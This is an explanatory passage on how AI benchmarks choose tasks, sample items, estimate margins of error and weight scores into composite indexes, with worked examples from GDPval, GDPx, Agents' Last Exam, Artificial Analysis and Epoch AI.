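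When candidate tasks come from a log of user requests, a system's score can also rise because users stop asking for what it does badly. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are for writing, where the system succeeds 90% of the time, and 20 are for spreadsheets, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 78%. If disappointed users stop bringing it most of their spreadsheets, leaving five spreadsheet requests for every 80 writing requests, the success rate rises to 86% even though the system hasn't changed. An evaluator who updates the test from the latest logs would report this increase as progress.

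### Human mental abilities

Psychologists' test batteries provide a list of abilities instead of jobs or requests. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which weights ten domains equally, is the clearest example of a test built from such a list. A task is included because psychologists found that it reveals something about how human minds differ, whether or not anyone would pay for it. For example, few jobs involve repeating a string of digits, but it is a good test of working memory.

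Mazeika and colleagues explain that the AGI score compares a system with one well-educated person, whereas their own approach looks at the remote economy, which combines the specialized skills of many people. No single freelancer is an architect, a composer and a contract lawyer, so a system could match an educated adult in all ten domains and still fail most of the projects.

The two kinds of list can work well together. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the agents' failures to weak mental abilities. For example, agents could not check a building design or a video game by looking at it. The projects show that an agent fails at architecture, and the list of abilities suggests why. It is much less clear how well ability scores would have predicted those failures.

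### Threat models

To inform release decisions, developers and government institutes start with a threat model of how someone might cause serious damage and ask at which stages an AI system's help would make the most difference. They then choose tasks where success would suggest that the system has the abilities needed to help at those stages.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI closely tracks an ability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The three areas that met these conditions were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to improve itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that cover many of the same risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for chemical, biological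 and cyber risks, among others.

These conditions reflect the view that a small chance of catastrophe deserves more attention than frequent minor harm. They leave out damage that builds up slowly, and in the same revision OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. Requiring that a risk be measurable is a bigger problem, because a danger can be serious even if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of less well understood risks for further research, which helps, but those risks don't trigger the same safeguards. Threat models also omit any attack their writers didn't think of.

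### Tasks that come with answers

Many benchmarks start more simply, from a large collection of problems that already have answers. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, mostly taken from existing exams. SWE-bench has about 2,000 problems from open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model has to fix each problem, and the project's own automatic tests show whether the fix works. Researchers don't have to write a marking scheme or pay a lawyer to read memos, so they can test a new model cheaply, and the same answer always gets the same mark.

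The drawback is that some kinds of work come with answers far more often than others. Sun and colleagues place SWE-bench's tasks in only five of their 55 fields. *TheAgentCompany* describes a related habit, in which research teams looked for tasks in their own computer activity. Tasks found this way tend to matter to computer scientists, and nobody considered how important the tasks were or how much time people spend on them.

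Convenience also shapes the benchmarks that start from a better list. Sun and colleagues need results that a program can usually check, Mazeika and colleagues need results that fit in a browser, and Patwardhan and colleagues need requests that make sense without a conversation. Some teams also filter tasks by what current AI systems can do. *JobBench* keeps a task only if agents together met more than 90% of its criteria over several attempts. This shows that the criteria are achievable, but it removes work that no current agent can do, so the scores overstate how well agents would do on the original list. The Remote Labor Index leaves out writing, which agents already do well, so its scores understate how well they would do on the list it started from.

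### The dispute over GDPx

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI, released a benchmark called GDPx and criticized the way other people choose tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam made a mistake by choosing domains according to GDP or O*NET. Their own 206 tasks, which they made with 14 specialized data companies, cover 11 domains:

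- chip design
- hardware design
- materials science
- biology
- cybersecurity
- software engineering
- finance
- quantitative trading
- law
- AI alignment
- recursive self-improvement, or AI research that improves AI

They deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and will become more so. For many tasks it already isn't worth paying for Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a future Fable 7, so anyone tracking the progress of the best models should test them where they will matter most.

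This is a good argument, because GDP measures the size of an activity rather than how much a better model would improve it. To use invented figures, suppose that a cheap model can already do $100 billion worth of routine office work as well as people can, so a better model would add nothing there. Suppose also that chip design is worth $5 billion and that a better model would raise its output by a fifth, adding $1 billion. Selection by GDP favours the office work, but chip design is the more useful thing to test if the question is what a better model would add.

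Some of GDPval's results support leaving government out. In 2025 the strongest models already nearly matched human experts on its government, retail and wholesale tasks. GDPx leaves much more room to separate the leading models, since the best model scored 12% on release day. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

The broader lists serve a different aim. Yiyou Sun told FrontierNews that the team built Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports. A test of 11 domains can't check a claim about almost all jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise want early evidence about AI's effects on the economy. A government that employs many of the affected people has good reason to consider the work of its own offices too.

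Broader lists can also lead to unexpected results. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored lowest in education, below 25%. Education isn't on the GDPx list. If the SemiAnalysis team has misjudged where AI will matter, its benchmark can't reveal the mistake, because it has no tasks in the fields the team left out.

A broad list of tasks can still produce a hard test. On the 38 hardest items of Agents' Last Exam, most of the systems tested in June passed none, and the best passed 2.6%. GDPval became easy at least as much because its tasks are short and self-contained as because of the sectors they come from. One of its government tasks is to answer an email about a savings plan. Matching people on such emails is little evidence that AI could run the office that receives them, so the case for leaving out government is weaker than it first appears.

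The three benchmarks are more similar than one would expect from the argument. All of them include finance, law and software, and Sun and colleagues added four fields to their list because official statistics lag behind new kinds of work. O*NET has no occupation for people who align AI systems, so a designer who relied on it alone would miss one of the GDPx domains.

Kan and colleagues give their advice for people who want to track frontier models. It is right for that purpose, but it is wrong to call the other approach a mistake. GDPx is designed to show which model is strongest on difficult work where extra strength is likely to be valuable. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are designed to show how much of today's professional computer work AI can do. An investor comparing laboratories would learn more from GDPx, and a labour ministry more from the other two.

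The choice of domains also has a side effect on the GDPx ranking. Its makers are interested in biology and cybersecurity because strong models could be very useful there, but safety teams also focus on these domains because of how dangerous such models could be. Fable 5.2 and Astra have safety filters that sometimes block these tasks, which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They see a case for either ranking, since a refusal makes a model less useful to a biologist but doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

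### What nearly every list leaves out

| Source of tasks | Unit | What gets a task in | Example | Main omissions | What counts as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and wages | Piece of office work | Large sector, high total pay, mostly digital | GDPval | Small sectors, manual work, conversation | What the economy spends most on |
| Catalogue of occupations | Completed project | Digital field, checkable result | Agents' Last Exam | Non-digital jobs, open-ended design | Breadth across professions |
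| Freelance market | Commissioned project | A person can do it alone and others can view the result | Remote Labor Index | Teamwork, client contact, most writing | What clients pay freelancers for |
| Records of use | Request | Users already ask for it | Anthropic Economic Index, *ShellBench* | Non-users, needs nobody brings to AI | Current demand |
| Psychology | Mental ability | It appears in a theory of human abilities | Ten-domain AGI score | Job skills, physical skills | Resemblance to a human mind |
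| Threat models | Dangerous ability | It could contribute to severe harm | Preparedness Framework | Slow or unforeseen harms | Avoiding catastrophe |
| Ready-made answers | Question or code fix | Someone has already marked it | MMLU, SWE-bench | Work without an answer key | Cheap, repeatable marking |
| Forecast of AI's impact | Specialist task | Experts expect strong models to matter there | GDPx | Government, real estate, routine work | Added value of a better model |

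Physical work is missing from almost the whole table. Patwardhan et al., Sun et al. and Mazeika et al. all explicitly exclude it. Sun et al. kept 117 of the 867 detailed occupations in the official US classification, so even a benchmark that covers all their fields draws on only about one occupation in seven. Excluding physical work is reasonable when testing software that has no body, but it makes the score misleading as a statement about "jobs" or "the economy".

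The lists that depend on pay also omit unpaid care, as do weights based on economic output. O*NET has no occupation for a daughter who looks after her father at home, and no client hires her on Upwork to do it. Much of her work is physical, but people might want an AI system's help with some of it, such as comparing care homes, appealing against a refused benefit or keeping track of six medicines. Records of personal requests can include some of these tasks if she already uses AI. Evaluators could also start from time-use surveys, in which statistical agencies ask people how they spent the previous day and count housework and care along with paid work.

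Most of the world's languages, and much of the work people do in them, are also missing. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam both start from catalogues of American jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) checks the coverage of 43 existing benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) by matching them to occupations in O*NET, an American catalogue. This method can find American jobs that benchmark makers have neglected, but not work that O*NET doesn't list. Artificial Analysis's main index is mostly English text, and the company tests other languages separately. A good result on a separate language test is some reassurance, but translating an American task into Swahili doesn't make it a task from Tanzania. To test whether a system can help with a land dispute there, an evaluator would need people who know Tanzanian land law to write the items.

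## Picking tasks from the list, and how many

Suppose a law firm has a list of the 10,000 contracts it reviewed last year, of which 9,000 are non-disclosure agreements and 1,000 are loan agreements. It wants to test an AI agent but can use only 100 of them. How it picks the 100 determines what it can conclude from the result. How precise the conclusion is depends on how many contracts it picks and how similar they are to one another.

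### Random, stratified and purposive samples

In a *random sample*, the firm picks contracts for the test by chance, and each has a known probability of selection. The agent's score then estimates its success rate on all 10,000 contracts, with a margin of error the firm can calculate. But a random 100 will contain only about ten loan agreements, too few to estimate the agent's success rate on loans precisely.

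For a *stratified sample*, the firm divides the list into groups and draws at random within each one, perhaps 50 contracts of each kind. If the agent handles 90% of the non-disclosure agreements correctly and 50% of the loan agreements, the plain average is 70%. That underrates the agent, because nine in ten of the firm's contracts are non-disclosure agreements. Weighting each group by its share of the firm's work gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50, or 86%.

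Taking equal numbers cuts the standard error for loan agreements from about 16 percentage points to 7, but raises the overall standard error from 3.5 to 3.9. If the firm cares only about the overall rate, it should take 10 loan agreements and 90 other tasks, which lowers the overall error slightly, to 3.3.

In a *purposive sample*, somebody picks the items by judgement. The firm's lawyers might choose contracts with missing clauses or strange drafting, because those worry them most. Such a test can show that the agent fails at something, and often why, but it can't show how often the agent would fail over a year's work. It suits release decisions, because one demonstration of a dangerous ability refutes the claim that the model lacks it. A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

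Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of items from ten benchmarks for AI agents, checking how well each subset estimated the result on the full benchmark. One method asked a language model to judge how difficult each item was and ran the hardest first. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item test of fixing software, GPT-5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of the items chosen this way and 27.4% of those chosen at random. The harder items are useful to an engineer looking for failures, but a buyer who took them for a fair sample would put the agent's success rate at 47% instead of about 73%.

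The best method for estimating the success rate resembled stratified sampling. It sorted items into groups by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then took the longest item from each group in turn. With a fifth of the items, it had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks. In one case it estimated GPT-5.2 Codex's score to within 0.8 points from 100 items, for $47 instead of $225. A random sample of 100 would typically be off by about three points. Because the method doesn't pick items at random within each group, the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply. Asgari and colleagues could check its estimates against the full benchmark, but the law firm has no such check for its own contracts.

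### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 items

Many entries on a list won't work as test items, so evaluators discard them before or after they draw a sample. RealReplicaBench, an online commerce test from the business-to-business marketplace Alibaba.com, is an extreme case. According to *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, by the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克, the team started with about 1.6 million conversations and extracted 200,000 workflows. It narrowed these to about 2,000 candidates of high commercial value, then kept the 107 that it could reproduce and whose outcome it could judge.

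In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Alibaba.com president Zhang (2026) gives the same figures for conversations, workflows and final items, but calls the benchmark CommerceAgentBench. Only the blogger mentions the 2,000 candidates and the reason for the last cut.

The early steps may have lost less than it seems from the numbers, since thousands of conversations can concern the same kind of job and one candidate can represent them all. The last step is more worrying because it removed about 19 of every 20 candidates, all of them commercially valuable, for reasons unrelated to how much the work matters.

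The surviving tasks are substantial. In one, Dana, a purchasing manager, returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to work out from ten of them what her project needs, find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, and flag three suspicious messages that ask for payment to a new account. It also has to save a draft reply, schedule a meeting and write a summary in a set format. A program then inspects the mailbox, calendar and files, and the agent passes only if all 23 groups of checks succeed.

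A program can grade this task because everything the agent needs is already in the mailbox and there is one correct supplier. A real buyer might also phone two of the suppliers and bargain. If the test included those calls, its makers would have to recreate the suppliers' side of the conversation for every model, and several deals might be equally good.

Claude Opus 5 passed 65 of the 107 items, or 61%. This result barely limits how well it might do on all 2,000 candidates. Its success rate on the whole set would be 3% if it failed every candidate the team dropped and 98% if it passed them all. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the 107 results where between them the rate lies.

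The team could learn more by drawing 50 of the dropped candidates at random and paying experienced traders to judge the agent's work on them. If the traders accepted 20, the estimate for the dropped candidates would be 40%, give or take 14 points, and the estimate for all 2,000 would be about 41%. Some candidates still couldn't be tested because nobody can restage them. Even so, the team would learn more about the 2,000 from these 50 judgements than from hundreds of extra items that a program can grade.

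### The bias towards work that a program can grade

Many benchmark makers, including those behind Agents' Last Exam, prefer tasks that a program can grade because such grading is cheap and consistent. This preference is especially harmful in AI evaluation because automatic checking also helps developers train models. According to The Decoder's report on comments by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, AI has improved most in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check answers and training can reinforce the correct ones. Tests therefore tend to include the tasks that AI does best.

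Suppose a program can grade half of an office's work, and an AI system succeeds at 80% of that half and 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 60%, but a test made only of gradable work will give 80%. Adding more gradable tasks will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 60%.

Such a test also exaggerates progress whenever AI improves faster on gradable work than on the rest. In the same office, if success on gradable work rose from 80% to 90% and nothing else changed, the test score would rise ten points, while the success rate across all the office's work would rise five.

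However, tasks that can be graded aren't necessarily easy. The blogger notes that the best models pass more than 70% of DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming jobs, but only one model got past 60% on RealReplicaBench. Programs can check the results in both. So we can only guess which way any one benchmark is biased until somebody tests a sample of the tasks its makers left out.

Evaluators can keep more open-ended tasks if they pay experts to judge the results, as the Remote Labor Index did. The experts will sometimes disagree, which adds noise to the score. That is often better than dropping the tasks and being unable to measure performance on them, since evaluators can measure the disagreement by having several experts judge the same result.

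### How many items are enough

Even a perfectly random sample can turn out easier or harder than the list it came from. If a system solves a share p of n independently drawn items, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95% of samples, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. The test has 66 items, so the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/66), or 5.8 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±11 points. The true rate on similar work could easily be 60% or 75%.

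Precision improves slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many items. For a system that solves about half of them, the margins are:

| Items | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 3,000 | ±2 points |

These margins cover only the chance variation from drawing items at random. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark makers sample this way. When makers pick items by hand, the formula estimates how much the score would vary if they had drawn them at random from a large pool of similar items. It doesn't account for any bias in their choice. Someone who only wants to know which model did better on those particular 66 items doesn't need this margin.

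Small samples are a particular problem when evaluators split a benchmark into categories. Zhang reports that no model led in every category of the commerce benchmark. One ranked first on market research and requests for quotes but fell behind on listing compliance and claims, so Zhang advises businesses to choose a model for each job. With 107 items in seven categories, the average category has about 15, and a score of 60% on 15 items has a margin of error of ±25 points. Several equally good models would probably also lead in different categories, so the benchmark is weak evidence for Zhang's advice, though the advice may well be right.

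Comparing two systems takes more items than measuring one. If each system gets its own random sample of n items and both have a success rate p of about one half, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Reducing the margin of error to two points takes about 4,800 items per system. Even then, a true gap of two points would exceed the margin only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 items per system.

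Testing both systems on the same items usually takes far fewer, because neither can get an easier sample than the other. Items that both solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference between their scores. If b is the share that only system A solves and c the share that only system B solves, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

If A alone solves 6% of the items and B alone solves 4%, about 960 items, a fifth of the earlier number, are enough to bring the margin down to two points. If the shares are 11% and 9%, it takes about 1,900. The saving disappears if the two systems' results are independent, since their results would then differ on about half the items. This method requires knowing which items each system solved, so published totals are not enough.

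### Repeated runs and related items

Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench item three times. This evens out differences between attempts, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about how a model would do on other items. If a quarter of the variance in Kimi's single-run results came from differences between attempts and the rest from differences between items, three runs would reduce the margin of error from 11.3 points to 10.4, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 9.8. Using the same 198 runs on 198 different items would reduce it to 6.5 points, but someone would have to write the other 132 items, which may cost much more than running the agent.

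The standard error formula also assumes that the items are independent. AA-Briefcase has 91 items, but they belong to just four simulated business projects, and the items within a project share files and context. A model that misreads one company's accounts may get several items wrong for the same reason. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If items in the same project have a correlation of ρ, and each project has m items, the effective number of independent items is

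n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 91 items, an average of 22.75 per project and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the effective number of items is about 17. The true correlation may be lower, because Artificial Analysis has models do each item in a separate run and gives later items standard versions of earlier work, so a mistake in one item doesn't automatically carry over to later ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective number would be about 44. These figures are only a rough guide to the benchmark's precision, because its main result is a rating from comparisons between models, not a pass rate.

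Writing more items for the same four projects wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 20 independent items. Spreading the existing 91 items over eight projects would raise the effective number to about 30.

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator draws tasks from a catalogue and writes items for each. With the same correlation, 20 tasks with 50 items each give about as precise an estimate as 93 independent items, even though the benchmark has 1,000. The evaluator would do better to draw more tasks and write fewer items for each, unless they also want to report how well a system does on each task.

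### Choosing items by difficulty

Many evaluators drop items that have become too easy. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. For its main index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40. The dropped problems were easy for those models, since even a problem with a 90% chance of being solved on each attempt would be solved in all 35 attempts only about 3% of the time.

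GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 problems. If it also solved all 30 of the dropped problems, it would score 84% on the full set, since (0.72 × 40 + 30)/70 = 0.84. The 84% measures how much of the full collection Astra can solve, and the 72% measures how well it does on the problems that still separate leading models. We can't infer from either score how much of physics research Astra can do, because the collection isn't a random sample of that research.

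Removing easy problems also makes gaps between models look larger. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the hard set, 11 points behind Astra. On all 70 problems the gap would be about six points, assuming both models solve every dropped problem. A weaker model may not solve them all. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45% on the hard set, and its score on all 70 would be 69% if it solved every dropped problem but 60% if it solved only 24 of them. Its hard-set score would be the same either way. Artificial Analysis also runs the full 70 as a separate evaluation, so readers don't need to rely on the assumption.

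Some designers choose hard tasks from the start. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) relay a suggestion from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, to make a benchmark so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. They recommend that leading models start at between 0.1% and 10%, and consider a benchmark dead if the best model scores 80% at launch. This makes sense for tracking progress, since a test that models can nearly solve at launch will soon stop measuring improvement. But a score of 5% on such a test doesn't mean that AI can do 5% of the work in that field, because the designers looked for tasks that it couldn't do.

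### Ranking agents with fewer items

Very hard items are also inefficient for comparing the systems that exist today. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical models that exam designers use, explains why. In its simplest form, the probability that a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The amount of information a result gives about the system's ability is P(1 − P), which peaks at that point at 0.25. If P is 5% or 95%, it falls to 0.0475, about a fifth as much. An item that almost every system solves, or almost every system fails, is therefore little help in finding out which system is better. Following Press's advice means measuring poorly now in exchange for a test that will still be useful in a year or two.

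Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, turned the theory into a rule for making agent tests cheaper: keep only the items with a past success rate between 30% and 70%. An item in that range gives at least 84% of the maximum information. The study checked on eight benchmarks whether the shorter tests ranked agents in the same order as the full ones. Each check applied the rule without using the results of the agents under test.

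The rule removed 44–70% of the items. The best selection method in each check produced a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. In the worst case, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Random subsets of the same size gave less reliable rankings because their quality varied a lot between draws.

Predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark was much harder. Ndzomga measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was at best 0.90 when the study held out one agent at a time. It fell to 0.65 for agents whose *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, was absent from the earlier results. On one web-browsing benchmark it fell below zero, although the correlation between the rankings stayed above 0.90. This is probably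 because a new scaffold changes how the short test relates to the full one, but in a similar way for most agents, so their order stays mostly the same.

The rule also needs enough items of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such items out of 65, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results for the rule.

A correlation of 0.90 is less reassuring when the top agents on a leaderboard have similar scores. The agents in the study ranged from weak to strong, and almost any reasonable test can tell weak agents from strong ones. One pair in ten came out in the wrong order, and most of those pairs probably had similar scores, as do the two leaders a buyer would be choosing between.

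The tasks in the range will change too, because a task that half of last year's agents solved may be easy for nearly all of this year's. The study's most realistic check used earlier submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 to predict how each new agent would do, but the leaderboard covered only about three and a half months after launch. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, periodically to catch this drift, and after any major jump in capability. A developer comparing this week's agent with last week's can save a lot of money by using the short version in between. The law firm can't use the short version to learn how many of its contracts the agent will get wrong, because the rule removes the easy and the very hard ones, which the firm also has to review.

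## Setting the weights and combining the scores

After running several tests, an evaluator can publish the results side by side or combine them into one number. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models does both, using results from Artificial Analysis. For Mistral Large 4, it shows 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, and an official overall score of 26.0.

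When each category has its own score, a company that wants an office assistant can compare models on knowledge work and ignore the other three scores. The evaluator also doesn't have to choose weights for the four categories. But someone still had to choose the tests and set weights within each category, because each category score is a weighted average of two or three benchmarks.

Reporting separate results also leaves the weighing to the reader. If two models were equally likely to come first on each of nine unrelated tests, one of them would lead on all nine in only 1 of 256 comparisons. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so one model leads on every test more often than that, but a reader choosing between two leading models will often face a trade-off. They will make it in their head, perhaps giving too much weight to the first column or the biggest gap, and nobody can check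 how they weighed the scores.

Publishing the weights behind a total score lets people object to them. If the evaluator also publishes the separate scores, readers can recalculate the total with their own weights. A company that gives knowledge work 70% of the weight and the other categories 10% each would score Mistral Large 4 at 34.8 instead of 26.0, and could rescore competing models the same way.

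### Nine benchmarks in one number

Artificial Analysis gives each of the four categories a quarter of the weight in its main index, the Intelligence Index, and divides that quarter among the category's benchmarks.

| Category | Benchmark | Work tested | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% |
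| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Knowing facts (10%) and not making them up (5%) | 15% |
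| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

The weights apply to whole benchmarks, so individual items affect the index by very different amounts. Solving one more of the 40 physics problems adds 0.25 points, as much as correctly answering 75 more of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions, which add about 0.003 points each for accuracy.

Most of the benchmarks produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an *Elo rating*, a kind of score used in chess. Judges compare two models' work on the same assignment, and the ratings summarize which models tend to win. Artificial Analysis also turns each model's results on a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria into simulated matches, which count towards the rating. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

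To put the rating on the same scale as the other scores, Artificial Analysis calculates

score = (Elo − 500)/2000

and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it scores 0.25. A model rated 1,100 scores 0.30. With a weight of 15%, that lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index.

The 2,000 in the formula works like a hidden weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the stated weight would still be 15%, but every gap between models on AA-Briefcase would count twice as much, as long as their ratings stayed within the range. An Elo rating has no natural maximum, so someone has to choose the divisor.

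A model's rating can also change when other models join the comparison. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating in the index when it adds the model. As Raschka points out, the rating on the model's page can still change later, which is one reason the average of the four category scores may not exactly match the official total.

### Different weights for law, medicine and finance

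Artificial Analysis also publishes six indexes for particular professions or fields. They use nearly the same benchmarks but weight each ability by how often it comes up in real tasks in the field. Four of them compare as follows:

| Ability | Law | Finance and accounting | Healthcare | Strategy and operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Long office projects | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
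| Reasoning | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Not making things up | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Using business software | 5% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Long documents | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

The weights for law and finance never differ by more than five percentage points, so a model's position in the two indexes will differ mainly if it scores much higher on knowledge of one field than the other. The weights matter more between law and operations. A 20-point lead in using business software adds one point to a model's lead in the legal index but seven in the operations index.

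The indexes mostly reuse general tests, apart from the questions about each field. The healthcare index also has its own benchmark of long patient records. The legal index leaves out Harvey's benchmark of legal work, even though Artificial Analysis runs it, so a law firm might want to look at Harvey's results as well.

Frequency also can't easily explain every weight in the table. Lawyers and doctors need to avoid making things up in all their work, so there is no obvious way to count how often this comes up. The weight seems to reflect how much harm a made-up fact could do. But if so, it is odd that healthcare has a lower weight than law, since a made-up drug dose can kill someone.

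### Reasons to give a task more weight

Different reasons for weighting can lead to very different weights. Imagine an office that receives 100 requests a day. Ninety are routine forms that take five minutes each, and ten are contracts that take three hours each. The same staff do both. A mistake costs $10 on a form and $10,000 on a contract. The AI systems on the market score between 70% and 95% on forms and between 60% and 62% on contracts.

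| Basis for the weights | Forms | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50% | 50% |
| Number of requests | 90% | 10% |
| Value of the staff time | 20% | 80% |
| Cost if every request went wrong | 1% | 99% |
| Range of the systems' scores | 93% | 7% |

The weightings in the middle three rows are all sensible, but they measure different things. Weighting by the number of requests estimates what share of them a system will handle correctly. Weighting by staff time gives a better idea of how much labour the system might save. The Vals Index takes a similar approach, with weights based on economic output. Weighting by how serious mistakes would be gives a better idea of the damage the system might do. Equal weights are a fallback when this information isn't available, and their effect depends on how the designer divides up the tasks.

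Even a large weight may not penalize severe failures enough. If a hospital's index gave half its weight to drug doses and half to paperwork, a system that got 2% of doses wrong would score only one point lower than one that got every dose right. It could make up that point by doing two points better on paperwork. The hospital would do better to set a minimum standard for doses and reject any system that misses it. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule within AutomationBench-AA. An agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, even if it meets every objective.

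Weights can also reflect how much the evaluator trusts a test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, to make the index harder for developers to game. It announced that such tests made up 60% of the total weight in the October version, a majority for the first time.

The last row of the table is about telling systems apart. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, developed a method of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 kinds of work activity and then combines the activities into 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark's weight is

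discrimination × coverage × recency.

Discrimination measures how widely the ten best recent models' scores are spread. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency is higher when the newest models have scores. All three range from 0 to 1, and multiplying them gives the benchmark's weight. A benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of 0.054, so it has little effect on the combined score even though it separates the best models well.

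The method's main advantage is that old benchmarks automatically lose weight as leading models all approach the maximum score. But the weights don't measure how much a task matters to a bank. Hudson acknowledges that a specialized compliance test will get little weight if few developers report results on it. Developers can therefore influence the weights by choosing which results to publish.

If all systems score about the same on a test, it adds about the same amount to every total in an ordinary average. The test already has little effect on the ranking, so its weight doesn't need to be reduced. Hudson's method needs to reduce the weight of such tests because it compares models in pairs and counts only which one scored higher. Without this adjustment, a lead of one point would count as much as a lead of 20.

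### When a small weight has a large influence

A test's influence on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much the systems' scores vary. For example, an index might give one test 80% of the weight and another 20%. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first test and 20 on the second, the tests contribute 1.6 and 4 points of variation to the index, so the second has more influence despite its smaller weight. If results on the two tests are uncorrelated, the second accounts for 86% of the variance in the totals.

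Evaluators can change how much a benchmark affects the index without changing the stated weights. For example, dropping the 30 easiest CritPt problems probably widened GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on that benchmark from about 6 points to 11. CritPt has a weight of 10%, so the lead now adds 1.1 points to the gap on the index instead of about 0.6.

A common remedy is to divide the scores on each test by their standard deviation, so that all tests vary equally before the weights apply. This makes the stated weights more meaningful, but it also gives small differences on one test as much influence as large differences on another. When every system scores between 95% and 99% on a test, the differences may come from chance or faulty questions. The standard deviation also depends on which systems are compared, so adding several weak models can change the order of the strong ones.

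### Fitting a scale to the results

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't use weights that somebody has chosen. It assumes that every benchmark measures the same general capability and uses a statistical model to work out how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

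where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its *slope*, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the formula from item response theory with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

A computer estimates all three quantities together from the available results. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. For example, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between may share some with each. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with 130.

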